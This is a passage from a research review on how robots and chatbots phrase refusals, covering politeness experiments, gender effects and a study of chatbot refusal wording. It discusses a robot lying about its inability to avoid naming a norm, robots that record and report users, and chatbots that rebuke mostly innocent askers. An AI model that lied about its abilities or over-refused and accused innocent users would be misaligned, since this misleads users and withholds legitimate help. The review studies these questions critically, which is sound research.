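The familiar reply has other problems. The robot guesses that Riley is impatient for Sam to return, which makes little sense as an answer to a claim that Sam is unqualified, and it accuses Riley of trying to get the team into trouble. Positive politeness can be much warmer than this. In the drawing experiment by Strait and colleagues, a robot said, "Great! Now, to add a nose, let's sketch a vertical oval", which is friendly but still tells the listener what to draw. People liked the robots more when they spoke this way, and found them less controlling. So people accept some friendly or indirect wording from robots, although those robots weren't refusing anything.

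Mott and colleagues wrote four versions of each request so that the results would not depend on one choice of words, but they wrote only one version of each reply. Their findings therefore apply more surely to those four replies than to the strategies behind them. A fairer test would vary style and clarity separately. A familiar reply could refuse outright ("No, friend, I'm not giving you Sam's code"), and a formal reply could avoid the question ("I am sorry. I had not expected such a request"). If people preferred the familiar refusal to the formal evasion, clarity would matter more than style.

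The experiments also had no human speaker for comparison, so people's preferences among this robot's replies cannot show that robots should speak differently from people. People might prefer a formal reply from a human teammate in charge of the pay codes too, and find "What a thing to say" just as unhelpful from that person.

### The manners people expect from a machine

Interviews offer some evidence of how people's expectations of robots and humans differ. Lumer and Buschmeier (2023), in *Should robots be polite?*, interviewed 17 German speakers, most of them students. The interviews began with politeness in general, which all the participants took to mean politeness between people. The interviewers then revealed a Furhat, the same kind of robot Mott and colleagues used, and asked how it would behave.

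The participants described two kinds of politeness in people. Rule-governed politeness consists of learned conventions, such as saying "thank you" or addressing someone with the formal German "Sie". Adaptive politeness responds to the individual, for example by listening attentively, phrasing a criticism indirectly or telling a white lie. They mostly expected the rule-governed kind from the robot. Fourteen described its politeness as neutral and focused on giving information, and eight expected it to stay constant. One said that a robot has no bad days, so it "would always be polite at a constant level".

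The formal refusal fits these expectations well because it uses a standard apology and a rule that applies to everybody, and would suit any teammate equally. The familiar reply depends on guessing Riley's mood and on a friendship with the robot. Expecting a robot to be polite at all times also fits poorly with the advice that it become harsher as requests get worse, though nobody in the interviews was asked about improper requests.

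The interviews supplement the American experiments because they come from a different laboratory and country. But people who expect a robot to be formal may not want it to be. Six participants thought the robot might be less than fully honest to spare someone's feelings, and nine wanted or expected to be able to adjust its manners at home, perhaps to a more relaxed tone. Expectations can also change quickly. Of the 11 people who gave a clear answer, five said their views had changed after a short conversation with the Furhat.

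Politeness theory offers another reason for robots to be formal. Lumer and Buschmeier (2022), in *Perception of Power and Distance in Human-Human and Human-Robot Role-Based Relations*, give Brown and Levinson's formula for the weight of a face-threatening act:

W = D + P + R

The letters stand for distance, the listener's power over the speaker, and imposition. Lumer and Buschmeier asked 88 German speakers online to rate relationships between fictional people, or between a person and a robot. Participants rated a person as having more authority over a robot colleague than over a human one. They also saw more distance between a person and a long-standing colleague when that colleague was a robot.

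Suppose refusing a colleague has an R of 3, and D and P are both 2 for a human speaker but 3 and 4 for a robot. The refusal then weighs 7 from the human and 10 from the robot. These invented numbers show why the same words could seem more presumptuous from a robot. According to the theory, a heavier threat calls for a strategy further down the list, so a robot should prefer the formal reply to the blunt or familiar one. By the same reasoning, it should also prefer the vague reply, but that reply did badly, perhaps because it didn't give an answer.

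### What people wanted to know about the robot

Only five of the online participants' 200 written comments mentioned the robot's choice of language. The comments answered a question about what further context participants would want, so they are better evidence of people's concerns about such robots than of the reasons for their ratings.

About 75 people wrote about how the robot worked. Some assumed it chose replies from a database or recognised keywords, and others wondered whether it was learning from what people said to it. About 65 wanted to know how it took severity and circumstances into account, or what had happened between the teammates before. One wrote that a harsher reply would be justified if Riley often made such requests, and a politer one would make more sense for a first request.

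That comment suggests that a robot could begin with the formal reply and become blunter if someone persists, instead of choosing how harsh to be by the severity of a single request. The experiments can't show whether people would prefer this, because the exchanges were separate and always ended after one reply. Another participant asked whether the robot would keep refusing if Riley pushed it or eventually give in, which the films didn't show.

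However, the robot would have to remember people's past conduct to take account of it, and about 20 people worried about what it recorded and who would see the data. Several asked whether it would report Riley to Sam or to a supervisor. The researchers had not prompted them to think about surveillance and had presented the robot as a helpful teammate.

Others asked about the robot's power. Seventeen people wondered about its ability to enforce its designers' norms, which for some included punishing teammates, and 16 asked whether the organisation had given it authority over the workers. About 15 were concerned about the values or biases of its creators. Such facts could make the same refusal more or less serious. For example, "we don't ask such things" is only a reminder if the robot keeps no record, but it may be the start of a disciplinary case if the robot reports every improper request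 to a manager.

A robot that rebukes people has to observe them, judge what they say and perhaps remember it. Mott and colleagues argue that the risks of giving a robot those abilities may sometimes outweigh the benefit of having it speak up. For example, teenagers might confide in a companion robot about their mental health without realising who else could see what they had said. Mott and colleagues conclude that designers should give these concerns priority over finding the most appropriate reply.

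## Should a robot say that it cannot, will not or must not?

A refusal usually comes with a reason, and the reason affects what the listener does next. Suppose someone alone in an office tells a robot to bring them the cash box. If the robot answers that the box is too heavy, the person may go and find a trolley. If it instead answers that the money isn't theirs to take, it is citing a norm, and a trolley wouldn't remove that objection.

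People often explain their refusals. *A closer look at explanations in refusals* cites the sociologist John Heritage, who argued that explanations show the refuser is not at fault, which softens the threat to either side's face, or public self-image. A refuser who gives a moral reason also avoids blame, but by finding fault with the person who asked.

### Five reasons for refusing one command

In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) set out five conditions for accepting a command. They call these "felicity conditions", a term from the philosophy of language for the conditions a speech act must meet to succeed. The table applies them to the order "Bring me the cash box", with invented replies.

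| Condition | Refusal when it fails | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knows how to do it | "I don't know how to fetch things from the safe." | Someone teaches it |
| It is physically able to do it | "The box is too heavy for me." | A lighter box or a stronger arm |
| It has the time, and nothing more important to do | "I'm showing a visitor around." | Waiting |
| Its role obliges it to obey this speaker | "I fetch the cash box only for the office manager." | An order from the manager |
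| The act violates no norm | "That would be stealing." | New facts, such as the owner's consent |

Only the last reply calls the act wrong. A robot can refuse a decent request because of its role, so the reply about the manager need not be an accusation, though it may sound like one. Briggs and colleagues describe a care-home resident who asks a robot to help in their room when its duty is to stay in the common area. The robot would be mistaken to go, even though the resident has done nothing wrong by asking.

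When several conditions fail at once, the robot's software determines which reason the person hears. In the system Briggs and Scheutz built within DIARC, the robot first looks for a plan that would carry out the command. If it has none, it replies, "Sorry, I do not know how to do that." It checks its role and the relevant norms only if it has a plan, and it usually detects physical obstacles only when an attempt fails.

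If a robot checks whether it knows how to do a task before checking whether it should, and it has no plan for fetching a cash box, it would tell a thief only that it doesn't know how. That reply would be true, but it could prompt the thief to teach the robot. Briggs and Scheutz note that a robot able to learn should also consider who could teach it a task and how long that would take. If the command is improper, the robot would need to consult its norms before discussing how it could be taught.

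The order of the checks also explains why the Nao robot in their desk demonstration gave two different kinds of reason for the same danger. Its first refusal, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead," came only after it had accepted the goal and begun its walking routine, which used sonar to check for hazards. By the time the person repeated the command, the robot had stored the fact that there was an edge ahead. The command therefore failed the check on norms before the robot attempted it, and the robot answered, "But, it is unsafe."

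The rule behind the second answer is weaker than a prohibition. In words, it runs:

obliged to do X, and not permitted to leave X undone → adopt X as a goal

A robot may refuse an action that might harm anyone, including itself. The Nao was therefore allowed to refuse to walk, but no rule forbade it from walking. When the person promised to catch it, the robot no longer classified the walk as unsafe, so it lost its permission to refuse and obeyed. A rule against theft would normally need to be stricter, because an office robot must be forbidden to steal, not just allowed to refuse.

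### Hiding a moral reason behind inability

A robot could tell the would-be thief that the cash box is too heavy even when it isn't. This lets the person save face by dropping the idea without anyone calling it theft. Studies of refusals between people offer some indirect support for such tact. Requesters wanted to persist more, and argued their case more, when a refusal threatened their face more.

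Inability can also be hard to argue with when it is real and the other person can't change it. Some shops display a notice that the staff cannot open the safe, which gives a robber little reason to threaten them. A robot's false excuse about weight fails as soon as the person says, "Then open it and bring me the notes." The robot must then find a second excuse or give the real reason, when the person already has grounds to doubt the robot.

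The excuse also implies that the robot would have fetched the box if it were lighter, because listeners assume that a cooperative speaker gives the real reason. A clarification request implies willingness too, but the excuse makes that willingness conditional on the robot being strong enough. If implied willingness weakens a norm, as Jackson and colleagues suspected, a false excuse may do more harm than either a rebuke or a doubting question, even though it is a refusal. A new employee who overheard the excuse would learn nothing about the norm concerning petty cash.

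The excuse is also a lie. Briggs and colleagues warn against a related tactic, in which a robot appears to accept an improper request but never carries it out. They object that this may be deceptive and gives people a false picture of the robot, so the robot can lose their trust once they find out. Pretending to be too weak has the same drawbacks, and might lead coworkers to stop giving the robot heavy boxes that it could carry.

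These objections apply mainly when the robot names a particular inability. "I can't" by itself may imply much less. Indiana University's *Refusals*, a teaching page on Spanish, lists "I can't come to the party" as a direct refusal alongside "no". A person who says this may be able to come. "Can't" can also express a moral rule. Briggs and colleagues contrast "I can't do X! I would be a bad robot if I did that!" with "You can't ask me to do X!", and neither sentence is about the robot's abilities.

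No experiment in this line of research has tested whether a false excuse affects norms differently from a moral reason. The studies with the cash-box and Battleship films measured permissibility, but the robot in those films never avoided giving a moral reason by claiming that it couldn't obey. Researchers could test this by keeping the order to steal the same, varying only the robot's reason for refusing, and asking viewers whether it would be all right for someone else to take the box.

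### When "cannot" and "will not" are both true

When a person says they can't do something, it is usually clear whether they are unable or unwilling. An accountant who says "I can't sign this" about a false invoice is physically able to sign it. They mean that they won't, and perhaps that no decent accountant would.

The distinction is less clear for a robot. Suppose that its arm could lift the cash box, but its software rejects any plan that involves theft. "I cannot" is false if it refers to the arm's strength, but true of the whole machine, which as programmed will never select that action. "I will not" is an accurate prediction, but it may suggest that the robot considered stealing and could have decided otherwise. A person who hears it might try to persuade the robot, as they would a reluctant colleague.

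A robot that says "I must not" tells people there is a rule without saying what it is able to do. But it hasn't strictly refused, since people often do things they must not do. A clear answer may need to include both a refusal and the reason for it, as in "I won't take the cash box, because the money isn't yours."

Asking what would get the robot to comply may be more useful than settling which verb is most accurate. When the Nao said "cannot", a promise was enough to get it to comply. The refusal was helpful in that case, because an honest person could learn from the robot's reason what was missing. Briggs and colleagues argue that partners often discover a misunderstanding when one of them says "no". They rewrite a story by Isaac Asimov in which engineers on Mercury send a robot for selenium. In their version, the robot objects that the vapours there may damage it, then goes once it learns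 that people may die without the selenium.

A dishonest person can use the same information. Someone who hears "I fetch the cash box only for the office manager" knows to claim that the manager sent them. The Nao accepted the person's promise to catch it without any evidence that the person would keep it. So a robot that gives precise reasons needs some way to judge the answers to them. A vague "I can't do that" gives a dishonest person less information to use.

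Some robots could not give a better reason for refusing. Briggs and colleagues point out that systems that learn how to behave by watching people, or from people's guidance, may contain no explicit principle to cite. In Briggs and Scheutz's system, the programmers hand-wrote the code that looks up more specific reasons, case by case. When an attempt fails and the robot has no information about the cause, it says "Sorry, I cannot do that", so a bare "cannot" may mean only that the software found nothing else to report.

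### What people say to their colleagues

Employees face a version of this problem whenever a colleague asks them to do something dishonest. In *Denying What Workers Believe Are Unethical Workplace Requests*, Bisel and Kramer (2014) asked working adults across the United States to imagine being an office manager. In the scenario, a colleague asks them to write a company cheque to pay for the colleague's private lunch. This colleague was their boss for some participants, a coworker for others and a subordinate for the rest. All were told that the expense clearly broke company policy and would use up the month's discretionary money. They then wrote what they would say.

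The researchers analysed the replies of 234 people, after removing 37 who did not consider the request unethical. Two coders noted whether each reply gave a moral reason (such as calling the request wrong), a policy reason, or an operational reason about the cost to the organisation.

| Reasons in the reply | Share of the 234 people |
|---|---|
| Policy only | 56% |
| None of the three | 20% |
| A combination | 15% |
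| Moral only | 5% |
| Operational only | 3% |

Including answers that combined reasons, 68% of people cited policy and only 14% gave a moral reason, although everyone in the analysis had privately judged the request unethical. Neither percentage differed detectably according to who was asking. But people mentioned the operational reason, cost, more often when refusing their boss (30%) than when refusing a coworker (3%) or a subordinate (8%).

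The scenario probably led more participants to cite policy, because they had just read that a policy existed. But they had also read that the money would run out, and only around 14% gave that reason, if the three groups were about equal in size. So participants did not simply repeat whatever the researchers had supplied. The study is less informative about requests that no policy covers, where employees would have to find some other reason.

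Bisel and Kramer attribute the preference for policy to saving face. The judgment comes from the rule rather than the person citing it, so the colleague can keep their self-respect and the two can go on working together. For a robot, "Company policy doesn't allow me to do that" also has the advantage that it may be literally true. Unlike the excuse about weight, it indicates that a norm exists, and it does so without calling anyone a thief. The formal reply that participants in the politeness experiments preferred, "on this team, we don't ask such things", works in a similar way.

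The disadvantage of citing policy is that it doesn't explain why the rule exists. Bisel and Kramer worry that colleagues who always hear about policy may come to think that dishonest requests are wrong only because a rule forbids them, and will be unprepared when someone proposes a wrong that no rule covers. A robot might make this problem worse if it gave everybody in a company the same answer. However, the study recorded only what people would say. It did not test whether a policy reason changed anyone's view of the request, or even whether the colleague would have preferred that reason.

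Robots also have fewer reasons than employees to be so discreet. An office manager who accuses the boss of dishonesty may harm their career for years. A robot doesn't face that risk, though a company may still avoid buying one that calls its managers dishonest. So the fact that employees rarely give moral reasons is weak evidence that robots shouldn't give them.

About 2% of people responded with a joke. One asked whether they would next be "driving the get-away car after you rob the bank", which compares the request to a crime but still lets both people laugh. Joking like this would be risky for a robot, because the vague "What a thing to say" did so poorly in the politeness experiments.

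### Refusing with concern or with an alternative

Refusals can also include something besides a reason. To inform their simulation, Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 people to read ten short scenes in which a person gives a robot a clearly risky command. The participants were mostly in Ukraine, with an average age of 22. In one scene, a supervisor tells the robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity, and the robot responds in one of three ways:

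- It complies and lifts the crate despite the risk.
- It refuses with an expression of concern: "I'm worried this is unsafe – it could harm me or others."
- It refuses and offers an alternative: "I cannot lift this safely, but I can bring a dolly to move it."

Each person read all ten scenes and saw one randomly chosen robot response to each. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the robot averaged 2.84 when it complied, 6.11 when it refused with concern and 6.20 when it offered an alternative. People judged the robot safest when it offered an alternative and most empathic when it expressed concern. They also rated how appropriate each response was, but Kuzmenko and Shvai don't report the averages.

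The large difference is between complying and refusing. The two refusals differ by only 0.09 points, a negligible amount on a seven-point scale, especially with only about 180 ratings per response. The study also didn't test a plain refusal, so people may have trusted the robot because it expressed concern or offered help, or just because it didn't pick up a dangerous load.

Larger claims about wording come from the simulation, but its results add no evidence about people. In one test, Kuzmenko and Shvai removed the software's options to ask for clarification or propose an alternative. Obeying then caused harm in 5.0% of risky commands, up from 1.7%, and simulated trust fell from 0.94 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. With less familiar simulated users and conditions, harm rose from 9.9% to 12.5% and trust fell from 0.46 to 0.36.

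These figures measure how the software performed under the researchers' rules. One rule adds trust whenever the robot explains a refusal, so the paper's finding that explanations help sustain trust follows partly from that rule. The human ratings can't justify the size of that increase, because both refusals in the scenes included an explanation. Kuzmenko and Shvai acknowledge that they modelled the effects of clarifying and of proposing an alternative on its own, without observing them in the scenes.

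The human ratings cover trust, safety, empathy and blame, but nobody asked participants whether a refusal made the command itself seem more or less acceptable. The commands were also dangerous rather than dishonest. A supervisor who overloads a robot usually has a legitimate aim, such as moving a crate across the warehouse, which a dolly can achieve. With an immoral command, the robot has to find a decent aim behind the request. The person in the cash-box film wants a bonus for working alone, so the robot could reply, "I won't take the cash box, but I can help you ask the manager for a bonus." If someone wants a colleague's private messages in order to humiliate them, there may be no decent aim, and an offer of help would only suggest that the robot had misunderstood the request.

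## Does it matter who the robot seems to be and who hears the refusal?

A listener might accept a manager's refusal to fetch the cash box but resent the same words from a trainee or a robot. Brown and Levinson's formula predicts this because the weight of a face threat increases with social distance and with the listener's power over the speaker. A rebuke should therefore offend most from a low-ranking stranger.

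A robot's rank is hard to determine. It takes orders, which puts it below anyone entitled to give them. But the robot in the Battleship films was also a teacher, and the one in the pay-code story kept the score and controlled access to the team's pay. Hanson and colleagues cite research that attributes five kinds of power to robots: the right to give instructions, the ability to reward, the ability to punish, expertise, and the influence that comes from being liked or admired. A robot can have some of these without the others. The Battleship robot had expertise, while the pay-code robot might also have been able to reward or punish. The formula allows only one number, so it can't easily describe a listener who commands a robot and also depends on it to get paid.

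The formula also leaves out onlookers, though Wen and Williams's model includes them. A robot could use the organisation's hierarchy to estimate how much each onlooker's opinion matters to the listener. Suppose a rebuke has a face threat of 4, and an employee's concern for how they look is 0.5 in front of a friend but 3 in front of their supervisor. The friend's presence then adds 2 to the social harm of the rebuke, and the supervisor's adds 12. A robot following this model would speak more gently in front of the supervisor. Wen and Williams also suggest that correcting the person who broke the norm may matter more than correcting onlookers, because the robot can only guess at onlookers' mistaken beliefs.

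Experiments on refusals have hardly tested any of this. In the Battleship films and the pay-code story, the person the refusal protects is always out of the room, so neither experiment compared a refusal in private with the same refusal in front of that person.

The victim in Hanson and colleagues' own experiment also hears nothing, but the experiment gives some idea of what different listeners might need from a refusal. The researchers showed 97 Americans films in which someone tells a small Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty, or holds water or hot coffee. Each participant saw three commands and chose the best of four refusals for each. In the refusals, the robot gave a moral reason, its chance of missing, both, or neither.

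Participants included the moral reason in 258 of their 291 choices. They split almost evenly between the moral reason alone (132) and both reasons (126), however wrong or difficult the act was. Some who wanted only the moral reason thought the robot's throwing accuracy was irrelevant. Some who wanted both thought a user should know what the robot can do. These preferences may reflect two audiences, since someone who will give the robot more orders benefits from hearing that it throws badly, while a bystander mainly needs to hear that it objects.

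### A male or a female robot

People also give robots a gender, often from slight cues, and may then expect them to have the manners they expect of men or women. Jackson and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a new version of the Battleship films. They replaced Pepper, whose narrow waist and skirt-like base they considered feminine, with a Nao. Half the participants saw a robot called Bob, with a male voice and blue subtitles, and half saw Alice, with a female voice and pink subtitles.

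The two players were a man and a woman. Half of the participants saw the man make the improper requests, and the other half saw the woman make them. As before, everyone saw both requests, for the hint and the wallet, with both replies. The researchers analysed the ratings of 118 Americans, 64 men and 54 women. They excluded one person who failed an attention check and the only nonbinary participant, because one person's ratings could not support any conclusion. Dividing the sample by three gender factors left about 15 people for each combination.

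The researchers expected people to view the female robot less favourably, because people tend to associate assertiveness with men. They also expected male participants to view the robot less favourably, and all participants to do so when it refused a man. The table shows the gender effects they found when they analysed all five factors together. Partial eta squared is the variation an effect explains, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

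| Rating | Effect of gender | p | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | The robot seemed too polite when it refused a man | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| Harshness | Robots of the participant's own gender seemed less harsh | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Harshness | After the wallet request, the robot seemed less harsh towards a man than towards a woman | 0.030 | 0.04 |
| Directness | Compared with first impressions, ratings shifted upwards for the female robot relative to the male one | 0.044 | 0.04 |
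| Likeability | All five factors interacted | 0.008 | 0.06 |

The request and the reply mattered far more. Their separate effects on harshness, politeness and directness ranged from 0.19 to 0.40. The directness result may also mean very little, because the male robot had seemed more direct while explaining the game, and the refusals may simply have removed that difference.

The likeability result is too complicated to interpret directly, so Jackson and colleagues analysed men and women separately. After a rebuke, men tended to like the male robot more and the female robot less (p = 0.002, partial eta squared 0.15). Women tended to prefer a robot of the same gender as the person it was refusing. In follow-up tests, no two conditions differed significantly for either men or women.

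Jackson and colleagues consider their first prediction roughly supported. The second failed, and the result for the third was almost the opposite of what they predicted, since people seemed to want the robot to be tougher on a man. The researchers suggest that people more readily see men as deserving blame and women as deserving protection. A simpler explanation is possible because the players in the films were always one man and one woman, so the man was asking about a woman's wallet and the woman about a man's. Viewers may have cared about who stood to lose the money, or reacted to those two actors.

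A more serious worry is that the gender effects may be due to chance. An analysis with five factors tests 31 effects and interactions, of which 28 involve somebody's gender. Across harshness, politeness and directness, that makes 84 tests involving gender. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about four of them would be significant even if gender made no difference at all, and Jackson and colleagues report four. If the tests were independent, a result as strong as the one for politeness would turn up by chance about one time in six. The experiment therefore gives good reason to run a larger one with fewer questions, but it is weak evidence for any particular rule about gender.

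The results that don't involve gender are stronger. Viewers again found the rebuke too harsh for the hint and the question too mild for the wallet. In the first Battleship experiment, the rebuke missed the ideal by more than twice as much as the question did. This time the rebuke missed it by about 0.47 standard deviations and the question by about 0.59, so people minded excessive mildness at least as much as excessive harshness. Male participants also liked the robot less when it gave a rebuke for the hint, and the interaction between request and reply, which was unresolved in the first experiment, was clear among them (p = 0.001).

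### Answering sexist abuse

Katie Winkle at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm led two studies of a female robot that answers back when insulted. The robot isn't refusing a command, but its reply can still vary in how strongly it objects.

Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, showed films to 311 pupils aged 10 to 15 at a Swedish school. A talking robot head called Sara, with a female face and voice, invites a young man and a young woman to study robotics. It says it would especially like to work with girls because "the future is too important to be left to men". In the version for older pupils, the young man tells it to shut up, calls it an idiot and says girls belong in the kitchen. Younger pupils heard a milder insult. Sara then gives one of three replies:

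- It declines to engage: "I won't respond to that." Apple's assistant Siri gave this answer to insults at the time.
- It argues: "That's not true, gender balanced teams make better robots."
- It attacks: "No! You are an idiot. I wouldn't want to work with you anyway!"

Girls rated the robot's expertise, trustworthiness and goodwill highest when it argued and lowest when it declined to engage. Boys' ratings did not differ detectably between the replies.

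The effects on attitudes were smaller and less consistent. Pupils rated their agreement with several statements from 0 to 4 before and after the film. Among boys who heard the argument, agreement that girls find computer science harder fell from 1.66 to 1.41. Among girls who heard the attack, agreement that it is important to encourage girls to study the subject rose from 2.57 to 2.89, but their interest in learning about robotics fell from 2.42 to 2.00. Boys' interest also fell, and the drop was significant among those who heard the argument and among those who heard the refusal to engage.

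Winkle and colleagues conclude that the robot reduced boys' bias. However, they tested the change in each of six groups separately on each of four statements, and did not report whether the boys who heard the argument changed more than the other boys. One result with a p-value of 0.023 among 24 such tests is weak evidence.

The girls' loss of interest may be related to the robot's rank. Winkle and colleagues suggest that the girls saw a robot reciting a university's recruitment speech as a figure of authority, so when it called a pupil an idiot it was "punching down". Girls who were unsure of their own technical ability might have imagined being next. This is speculation after the event, but Brown and Levinson's formula misses that authority, which may entitle a speaker to be blunt, can also make an insult more frightening to everyone else in the room.

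In 2022, Winkle, Jackson and colleagues repeated the experiment with adults from universities in three countries, 66 in the United States, 82 in Sweden and 77 in Japan (*Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*). The robot was again more credible when it argued than when it declined to engage (Bayes factor 7.9). The data suggested that this advantage did not depend on country or the participant's gender. The evidence on counterattacking was inconclusive, so the results don't establish the claim in the paper's discussion that arguing gave the robot more credibility than counterattacking.

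The change in boys' attitudes did not recur when Winkle and colleagues tested adults, whose views on gender and computer science changed trivially at most, whichever reply they heard. Winkle and colleagues suggest that children may change their minds more quickly than adults, but the original result may also have been due to chance.

The two studies show that a female robot can object to abuse without losing credibility, and can gain some by giving a reason. But neither study included a male robot, so they can't establish the 2022 paper's claim that the female robot gained credibility by breaking a gender norm. A male robot might have gained just as much from the same argument.

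The adults also chose which of four responses Sara should give, but arguing was not an option. The most popular choice in every country was showing understanding without apologising. No women in Sweden or the United States chose an apology, but about 24% of women did in Japan, where it was the second most popular option. Counterattacking came second in Sweden and the United States and last in Japan. These differences are plausible, but the samples also differed in their fields of study and experience with robots, and the Japanese participants watched subtitled films with Western-looking actors.

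Even with these studies, very little evidence comes from outside the United States. The Swedish and Japanese participants judged answers to insults, and the mostly Ukrainian participants in Kuzmenko and Shvai's study judged refusals of dangerous commands. None of them rated whether a refusal made an immoral request seem more or less acceptable.

### Whether to follow biased expectations

If a larger experiment confirmed that people find the same rebuke harsher from a female robot, a company selling office robots with female voices could soften the robots' refusals until their ratings matched those of male robots, or keep the wording and accept the lower ratings.

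The best argument for softening is that face threat depends on what the listener hears. Jackson and colleagues themselves describe politeness as a matter of assessment, not a fixed property of a sentence. If listeners hear "It's wrong!" as firm from Bob and as hostile from Alice, the same script sends two different messages. Adjusting Alice's wording would let it convey the disapproval its designers intended. The person whose wallet is at stake also benefits from a refusal that works, and it would be unfair to put her wallet at risk to reform other people's ideas about women. The argument also has a commercial version. Winkle and colleagues report a view in a UNESCO study of digital assistants that companies are unlikely to change submissive designs until someone shows that the change won't put users off.

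The case against softening a female-voiced robot's refusals rests on the same premise as the case for moral refusals, that a robot's conduct can strengthen or weaken norms. If so, thousands of female-voiced robots that object more meekly than male-voiced ones will strengthen the norm that women should be meek. Their users will then find firmness from a woman even more jarring, and the next ratings will seem to justify still softer wording. Hanson and colleagues warn that closely following people's expectations of polite refusals may reinforce sexist stereotypes. They also cite Williams's argument that many robot designs reinforce oppressive power structures by default.

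To be tougher on men than on women when refusing commands, a robot would have to decide who is a man and who is a woman. In *Voice in the Machine*, Williams objects that this labelling treats gender as binary and that mislabelling someone can be traumatic.

Williams doubts that designers can realistically avoid the dispute by building robots without a gender, because people apply gendered norms to patterns of speech as well as to voices and bodies. Galatolo, Winkle and colleagues write that designers may instead be tempted to use a robot's gender to make it more persuasive, even though this risks spreading stereotypes.

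The two sides disagree partly about facts that nobody has established. Softening a refusal is worthwhile only if biased expectations make a firm one noticeably less effective. The 2020 experiment did not test this, because it measured impressions of the robot and not whether anyone dropped the request. The effects of gender on those impressions were small and may be due to chance. Supporters of firm refusals claim a wider benefit, but that benefit requires robots to be able to change what people expect of women, and a single film did not detectably change adults' attitudes in 2022.

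On this evidence, a company would gain little by writing different refusals for male and female voices, and doing so would certainly treat them unequally. The company can use people's ratings without adopting their biases by trying each refusal in several voices and dropping wording that is rated poorly in all of them. The rebuke for asking for a hint would be rated poorly in any voice. If a refusal were rated poorly only in a female voice, the company would have to choose between the two arguments, and collecting more ratings would not resolve that choice.

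## Do these findings hold for chatbots and voice assistants?

Far more people talk to chatbots than to robots like Pepper. Jackson and Williams wrote in their 2019 paper on the computer films that nobody knew whether a clarifying question has the same effect when it comes from a voice assistant such as Siri. The main studies of chatbot refusals since 2024 compare refusals with each other or with full answers, and don't measure how acceptable people find an act before and after a clarifying question. Any claim that a chatbot's clarifying question weakens a norm is therefore an inference from the robot studies.

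These findings may not hold for chatbots and voice assistants. A chatbot usually has no body, which could make people less inclined to treat it as a social agent. In the tower experiment, students held back about as often when the robot's protest appeared on a laptop screen as when it was spoken, which suggests that a voice isn't essential. But the robot was still physically present, kneeling with its head in its hands.

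A chatbot user is also usually alone. In Wen and Williams's model, a rebuke's benefits and harms add up over everyone present. If only the user is present, a rebuke can't teach bystanders anything or embarrass the user in front of them. A voice assistant in a family kitchen is more like a robot in this respect, because children may hear both the request and the reply.

The person asking a chatbot for help may well be innocent. Viewers of the Battleship films could see that the wallet belonged to somebody else, but a chatbot often has only the words of the request. Someone who asks how to open a locked filing cabinet may have lost the key. If 1,000 people send this message and 20 of them want to steal something, a chatbot that answers with a rebuke wrongly accuses 980 people. Unlike a shop assistant who misjudges one customer, a company that trains a model to use a bad wording repeats the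 mistake in every similar conversation.

Finally, a chatbot usually gives people information they may use later, while the robots in the experiments were told to do the wrong thing themselves. Software agents that can send messages or delete files are more like the robots. If an employee tells such an agent to destroy evidence and it asks "The shared folder or the archive?", its question implies that it is willing to do so, for the same reason that Pepper's question did.

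### How chatbots word their refusals

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classified chatbot refusals using much the same politeness theory as the robot researchers. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the Qwen family, counting a model twice if they tested it both with and without its reasoning mode. They took 132 of the prompts from a standard set of harmful requests and 68 from real conversations with chatbots. The prompts covered 14 categories, including violent crime, defamation and specialised advice.

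The classification has three layers, the first of which is whether the model did what the user asked. Models refused in 77% of cases, complied fully in 17% and complied partly in 4%. In most of the remaining cases, the provider's safety filter blocked the exchange before the model could reply. Refusals were most common for violent crimes (95%) and least common for specialised advice (47%).

The second layer records the main reason given in each of the 2,461 refusals.

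| Reason | Example | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, illegality or wrongness | "Promoting violence is unsafe and unethical." | 70% |
| None | "I can't help with that." | 23% |
| The system's own rules | "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that." | 6% |
| Inability | "I do not have sufficient information to answer this question." | 1% |

This is almost the reverse of Bisel and Kramer's survey, in which most people would have cited policy to a dishonest colleague and few would have given a moral reason. The comparison is rough, because charging a private lunch to the company is a much smaller wrong than those in most of the prompts, and employees have to go on working with the colleague. Li and colleagues also recorded only one reason per refusal, normally the one closest to the words of refusal, so they would have missed some mentions of policy. Even so, chatbots commonly give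 moral reasons, which most people in the survey would not have given.

The third layer covers the wording. Li and colleagues report some of the overall figures in the next table directly. The figures marked "about" are averages of their results for each model, weighted by how often that model refused.

| Feature of the refusal | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| States outright that the model won't do it | 90% |
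| Describes the request or its aim as wrong | about 62% |
| Offers other help without yet giving any | 55% |
| Gives other help | 39% |
| Recommends a better course of action than the one requested | about 36% |
| Apologises or expresses regret | about 22% |
| Expresses sympathy or concern | about 14% |
| Sounds unsure, as in "I may not be able to do it" | 0% |

Li and colleagues' 62% includes refusals that called only the act illegal or harmful. These blame the speaker less than what the robot researchers call rebukes, so the 62% is not the rate of rebukes in that sense.

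The models also refuse in very different ways, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the main comparison, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, apologised in 94% and called the request wrong in 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a moral reason in 92%, called the request wrong in 82% and apologised in 1%. Across the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the apology rate fell from more than 90% in early 2024 to between 0 and 4% in early 2026. Li and colleagues leave open whether the companies intended this or it was a side effect of training for something else.

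Two of the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-5.5 then labelled all 3,200. Its labels matched the human labels well on what the model did and on its reason, but less well on some features of wording. The figure for recommending a better course of action is the least reliable. When Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the same 100 responses as a check, it found only 6 of the 20 such recommendations that the humans identified. The overall pattern seems stable, since a second collection with partly different prompts gave nearly the same results.

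Nobody in this study rated how it felt to receive the refusals. Li and colleagues worry that frequent moral criticism may shame or provoke users. This concern follows from politeness theory but remains a prediction.

### Whether wording follows the severity of the request

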